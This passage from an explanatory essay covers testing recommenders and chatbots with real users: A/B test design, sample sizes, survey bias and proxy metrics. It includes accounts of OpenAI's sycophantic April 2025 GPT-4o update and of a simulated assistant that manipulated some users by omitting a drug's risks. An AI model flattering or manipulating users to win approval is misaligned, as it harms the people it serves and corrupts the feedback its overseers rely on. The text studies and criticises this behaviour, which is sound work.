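Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still did not end up further apart than those who had used no chatbot, probably because even slanted advice contains information. People also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

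The two sets of results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one over weeks of personal conversation, while Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared single decisions made with an ordinary chatbot and without one. Both found that extra agreeableness has some effect. But users seem to like it only up to a point, and an agreeable assistant does not necessarily push people further the way they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard chatbots did not change attitudes on four divisive political issues, although versions designed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

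### When influence is legitimate

Some systems are meant to influence people. People use a tutor to become interested in mathematics and a therapist to stop wanting things that harm them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which changes drivers' behaviour so that its warnings come true less often. A ban on all influence would rule out these systems too, so designers need a way to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

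Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender tampers with users if it would have behaved differently had it been unable to affect their tastes. A good music teacher who plays opera to a beginner would meet this definition, and so would a feed that promotes outrage. The definition shows where a system has an incentive to influence people, but someone must still judge whether the influence is good or bad.

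One proposed test is whether the user would have changed in the same way without the system. This protects users from being steered, but it counts against a tutor who sparks an interest the student would never have developed otherwise. ParetoUD's test requires that no version of the user be worse off than without the system. It allows the tutor if both the bored beginner and the later enthusiast prefer the lessons to having none. It would reject many treatments for addiction, because the person who still wants the drug would rather be left alone.

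Another test is how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. By this standard, the chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did well when it gave people facts that made them more accurate, and Williams and colleagues' assistant did badly when it left out a drug's risks. The test is harder to apply to tastes, such as a liking for opera or outrage, because people seldom acquire them through argument.

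Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their framework to meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to want. For example, a user who finds opera dull might still approve of learning to like it, and one who enjoys outrage might object to having acquired the taste. A designer could ask users about their meta-preferences before the system has had much chance to influence them. The answers would not settle every case, because people can't always predict which changes in themselves they will be glad of, and a system that changes tastes may also change meta-preferences.

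## Checking the optimised system with real users

A higher inferred reward is little evidence that a new version helps people, so designers have to check it with real users. The usual check before a full release is an A/B test, in which designers randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike except by chance, so a large enough difference between them is very probably an effect of the change. Whether the test can show that this effect is an improvement depends on what the designers measure.

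### How a test can repeat the original error

Suppose the designers took long sessions as a sign of reward, and the optimiser made the content more moreish. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if moreishness rose from 0.5 to 0.9, an A/B test would correctly show a 73 per cent gain in session length, although users would lose most of the benefit. Testing more people would only make the designers surer of the gain. The test could show whether the user model had predicted behaviour correctly, but it could not expose the designers' mistake, because it relies on the same assumption that long sessions are a sign of reward.

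*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from online platforms and universities know about long-term effects. In one experiment it describes, Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A short test that counted queries as engagement could have favoured the worse results.

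### What to decide before the test

The designers should choose the main outcomes before they see any results. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level and the change has no effect on any of them, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant.

At least one main outcome should be a measure that played no part in training. Thumbs-up ratings that served as a reward can't also serve as an independent check, and neither can survey answers that already influence the ranking through a predictive model. The designers could instead ask people a few days later whether they got what they came for, or have raters compare results from both versions without knowing which is which. Even a new question may not be independent, because someone who enjoys flattery may praise it in a survey as well as with a thumbs-up.

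The test also has to measure an outcome that the change could plausibly affect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Instagram study in which hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but did not change general well-being. They suggest asking users about a whole session, as a compromise between questions about single items and questions about life in general.

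Some users need to stay on the old version throughout the test, because comparing this month's users with last month's would mix the effects of the change with those of holidays and news. But the old version can drift if both versions learn from the same pool of new data. Keeping the data separate prevents this, but then each version learns from different data than it would after a full release.

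Designers should also decide in advance which groups of users to examine separately. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a 1 per cent change across all users may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the assistant manipulated only 2 per cent of users, and an average across all users would have hidden this.

### How many people to ask

Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied, and the designers want to be able to detect a rise to 62 per cent. They test at the 5 per cent level and want 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of survey answers they need in each arm of the test is

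(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.02² ≈ 9,300.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.02 is the rise the designers want to detect. If 1 per cent of people respond, the designers have to ask roughly 930,000 people in each arm, and far more to detect a smaller improvement.

| Satisfied users rise from 60% to | Answers needed in each arm | People to ask in each arm at a 1% response rate |
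|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 62% | 9,300 | 930,000 |
| 61% | 37,500 | 3.7 million |
| 60.3% | 418,000 | 42 million |

The last row is realistic. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5 per cent, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Starting from 60 per cent, that would be a rise of 0.3 points. Designers who want results for separate groups would also have to ask more people. To detect a two-point rise within a tenth of users, they would have to ask 9.3 million people in each arm, unless they could select members of that group.

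With 9,300 answers in each arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the observed difference, which limits what a rule for withdrawing the new version can achieve. The designers might agree to release the new version if the whole interval lies above −1 point, withdraw it if the whole interval lies below zero, and otherwise continue the test. They also need to decide in advance how often to check the results. If they check ten times and act on the first significant result, a change with no effect has about a 19 per cent chance of looking significant at some point, so repeated checks need a stricter threshold. For serious harms, such as dangerous advice, they should be ready to withdraw the version without waiting for statistical significance.

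### Who answers

People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. If a share r of the people asked respond, then

true average − respondents' average = (1 − r) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average).

When the response rate is 1 per cent, the error is almost the whole difference between users who answer and users who don't, and collecting more answers at the same rate does not reduce it. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes an in-product survey with a response rate of about 0.6 per cent, in which both the response rate and the answers varied between groups of users.

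An A/B test cancels this error if it is the same in both arms, but a new version may change who answers. Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied with each version, and every user has a 1 per cent chance of answering the survey, except that satisfied users of the new version have a 1.1 per cent chance. Satisfaction has not changed, but the survey will show it rising from 60 to 62.3 per cent, which is more than the rise the test was designed to detect.

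In this case the designers would notice the new version's higher response rate, but they would not if the chance of responding rose to 1.04 per cent for satisfied users and fell to 0.94 per cent for the others, because both arms would then have a response rate of 1 per cent. The survey would nevertheless show 62.4 per cent satisfaction with the new version.

A common correction for survey non-response gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. *USM* (2024) describes a recommender that predicts each user's chance of submitting a survey and weights each answer by the inverse of that chance, so an answer from someone with a 1 per cent chance counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2 per cent chance. This works if the prediction accounts for whatever links responding to satisfaction, but it does not help when two users look identical in the data and only the satisfied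 one answers.

Surveys inside a product also miss people who have left. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and five of the other 40 leave, satisfaction among those who remain rises to 63 per cent, though nobody is better off. The designers should therefore sample from everyone originally assigned to each version, try to reach those who have stopped visiting, and report how many left each version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

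OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this harmful update passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, scoring the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns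 of use, so part of the evidence for the update came from the kind of feedback that had helped train it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation used to approve releases measured it either. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

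Over the weekend after the release, staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore established what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it went ahead, but it was less certain about the cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier in the same week, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account gives an early assessment that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence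 that it did so broadly. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would have tested the cause directly.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to the version OpenAI chose. Return visits would therefore have counted in favour of the update. Three employees also said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release, which suggests a more specific warning than OpenAI's account describes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version that OpenAI restored. Because a rollback can bring back the same problem, designers should keep an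 older version that has passed independent checks.

The investigation also shows why average approval is not enough. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 34,000 users in each arm of a test, which is feasible for a large service. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring of 2025, so no A/B test of any size would have found such an increase.

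After the episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned trials with volunteers. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It continued to track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

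When training its next major model, GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score in an offline evaluation fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less so for paying users. The system card does not say whether the evaluations scored sycophancy differently from the training reward. If both used the same scoring method, the evaluations would have missed any kind of flattery that the method could not detect.

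For a later update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, whose judgement doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed a reply. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for sensitive conversations.

Many users did not welcome the less flattering model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found GPT-5 cold. They also report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In February 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used that model every day and that some were protesting. A team judged by daily use would have had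 reason to bring back some of the flattery.

### An independent test on three platforms

People outside a platform can also run such tests. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people. They randomly assigned participants to one of five new rankings or to the platforms' own, and registered ten main outcomes in advance. The new rankings promoted material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources. The table compares the combined results for the five new rankings with those for the platforms' own.

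| Outcome | Effect of the new rankings |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | 0.027 SD lower |
| Quality of users' experiences on the platforms | 0.038 SD lower |
| Active time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day lower |
| Active time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day lower |
| Active time on X | 0.32 minutes a day higher |

Hostility fell by the equivalent of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale measuring how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other. An earlier ten-day experiment on X found a similar fall of 2.1 points. There was no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, among other outcomes.

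The paper's title describes less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best one even for engagement. A designer therefore should not assume that every gain for users reduces use.

Measuring several outcomes also revealed a difference between two rankings that reduced hostility by similar amounts. Adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced it by 0.042 SD. But people whose feeds had extra news reported worse experiences (by 0.068 SD), while the other ranking had no significant effect on experiences.

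The effects are small, and the evidence is limited. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. About 62 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Responses fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others. If none of the rankings had any effect, and the ten outcomes were independent, three or more would look significant about 1 per cent of the time. It is therefore unlikely that all the significant results are due to chance, although any one of them could be due to chance.

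An experiment on a few thousand people also can't show how writers would change their posts if a platform adopted the ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect them to write more constructively, which would increase the benefit. Writers might also learn to produce posts that the classifiers wrongly label as constructive.

### How long to keep a group on the old system

Some effects take months to appear in full. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remainder continues to halve every month, 15 per cent of the effect will have appeared after one week, 28 per cent after two weeks and 88 per cent after three months. A two-week test would then need about 13 times as many users as a very long one to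 detect the same change.

Other effects fade. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. Effects can also change direction. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the service at first but more after a year. Short tests also over-represent frequent visitors. A one-week test includes everyone who visits daily but only about a quarter of those who visit once a month.

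A long-term holdout, a small random group of users who stay on the old system for months or years, can show the combined effect of many updates. With ISO, comparing users of the current version with a group still using the original would show whether small mistakes had added up over several rounds. It would not show which update was responsible, so the designers would still need to test each important change separately.

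Running a holdout takes a lot of work because engineers have to maintain an old version of the system alongside the new one. If the new system is better, people in the holdout also go without the improvement. Platforms therefore tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes.

### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. For most decisions, designers rely on a proxy metric, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. *PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable if its effects correlate with long-term effects across past experiments, if it leads to the same decision as the long-term outcome in most of them, and if both hold for every group of users. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a platform's old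 A/B tests to combine several short-term measures into one weighted proxy.

The simplest proxy for a long-term measure is an early reading of that measure, and Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate proxies often do no better. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week results led to the same decision as the two-month results. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

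These figures offer limited reassurance. If nine in ten tests ended in a decision not to launch, a rule of never launching would also be right 90 per cent of the time. A platform that ran 10,000 tests a year with 95 per cent agreement would still make 500 decisions that a longer test would have reversed. The workshop's participants reported that results change direction more often when a platform alters how it ranks content quality, where engagement is already a poor guide to what users value. The comparisons also rely on the platforms' own measures, so a proxy that predicted return visits perfectly would still have favoured the sycophantic version of GPT-4o if that version's early gain in daily use had lasted.

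Proxies drawn from ordinary logs can be misleading because people with more free time both click more this week and visit more next year, even if the clicks don't affect the visits. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Participants in the workshop therefore preferred to learn proxies from past experiments.

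Even then, early clicks can seem to predict a change's long-term effect by chance. Suppose a platform runs many tests of changes that do nothing. In some, the new version happens to get keener users, who click more in the first week and visit more six months later, so the two measures rise together across the tests. The designers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. Both halves will reflect any real effect of the change, but if the new version happens to get keener users in one half, it is no more likely to get them in the other.

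A proxy can also stop working once people optimise for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then raises day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. That link no longer holds, because the team has produced the activity in a new way. Similarly, a proxy learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, may mislead a team that uses it to judge another, such as a new ranking.

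Past experiments are also least informative about harm. Teams usually stop a test early when the results look bad, so the tests that run for months are mostly ones that started well. A proxy learned from them may predict how much a good change will help, but it has rarely been tested on harmful ones. Designers could fill this gap by letting some tests with mildly unfavourable results run longer, provided that the likely harm to users is small. Sigerson and colleagues report that a few long experiments are enough to check a proxy, though learning one from scratch takes many more.
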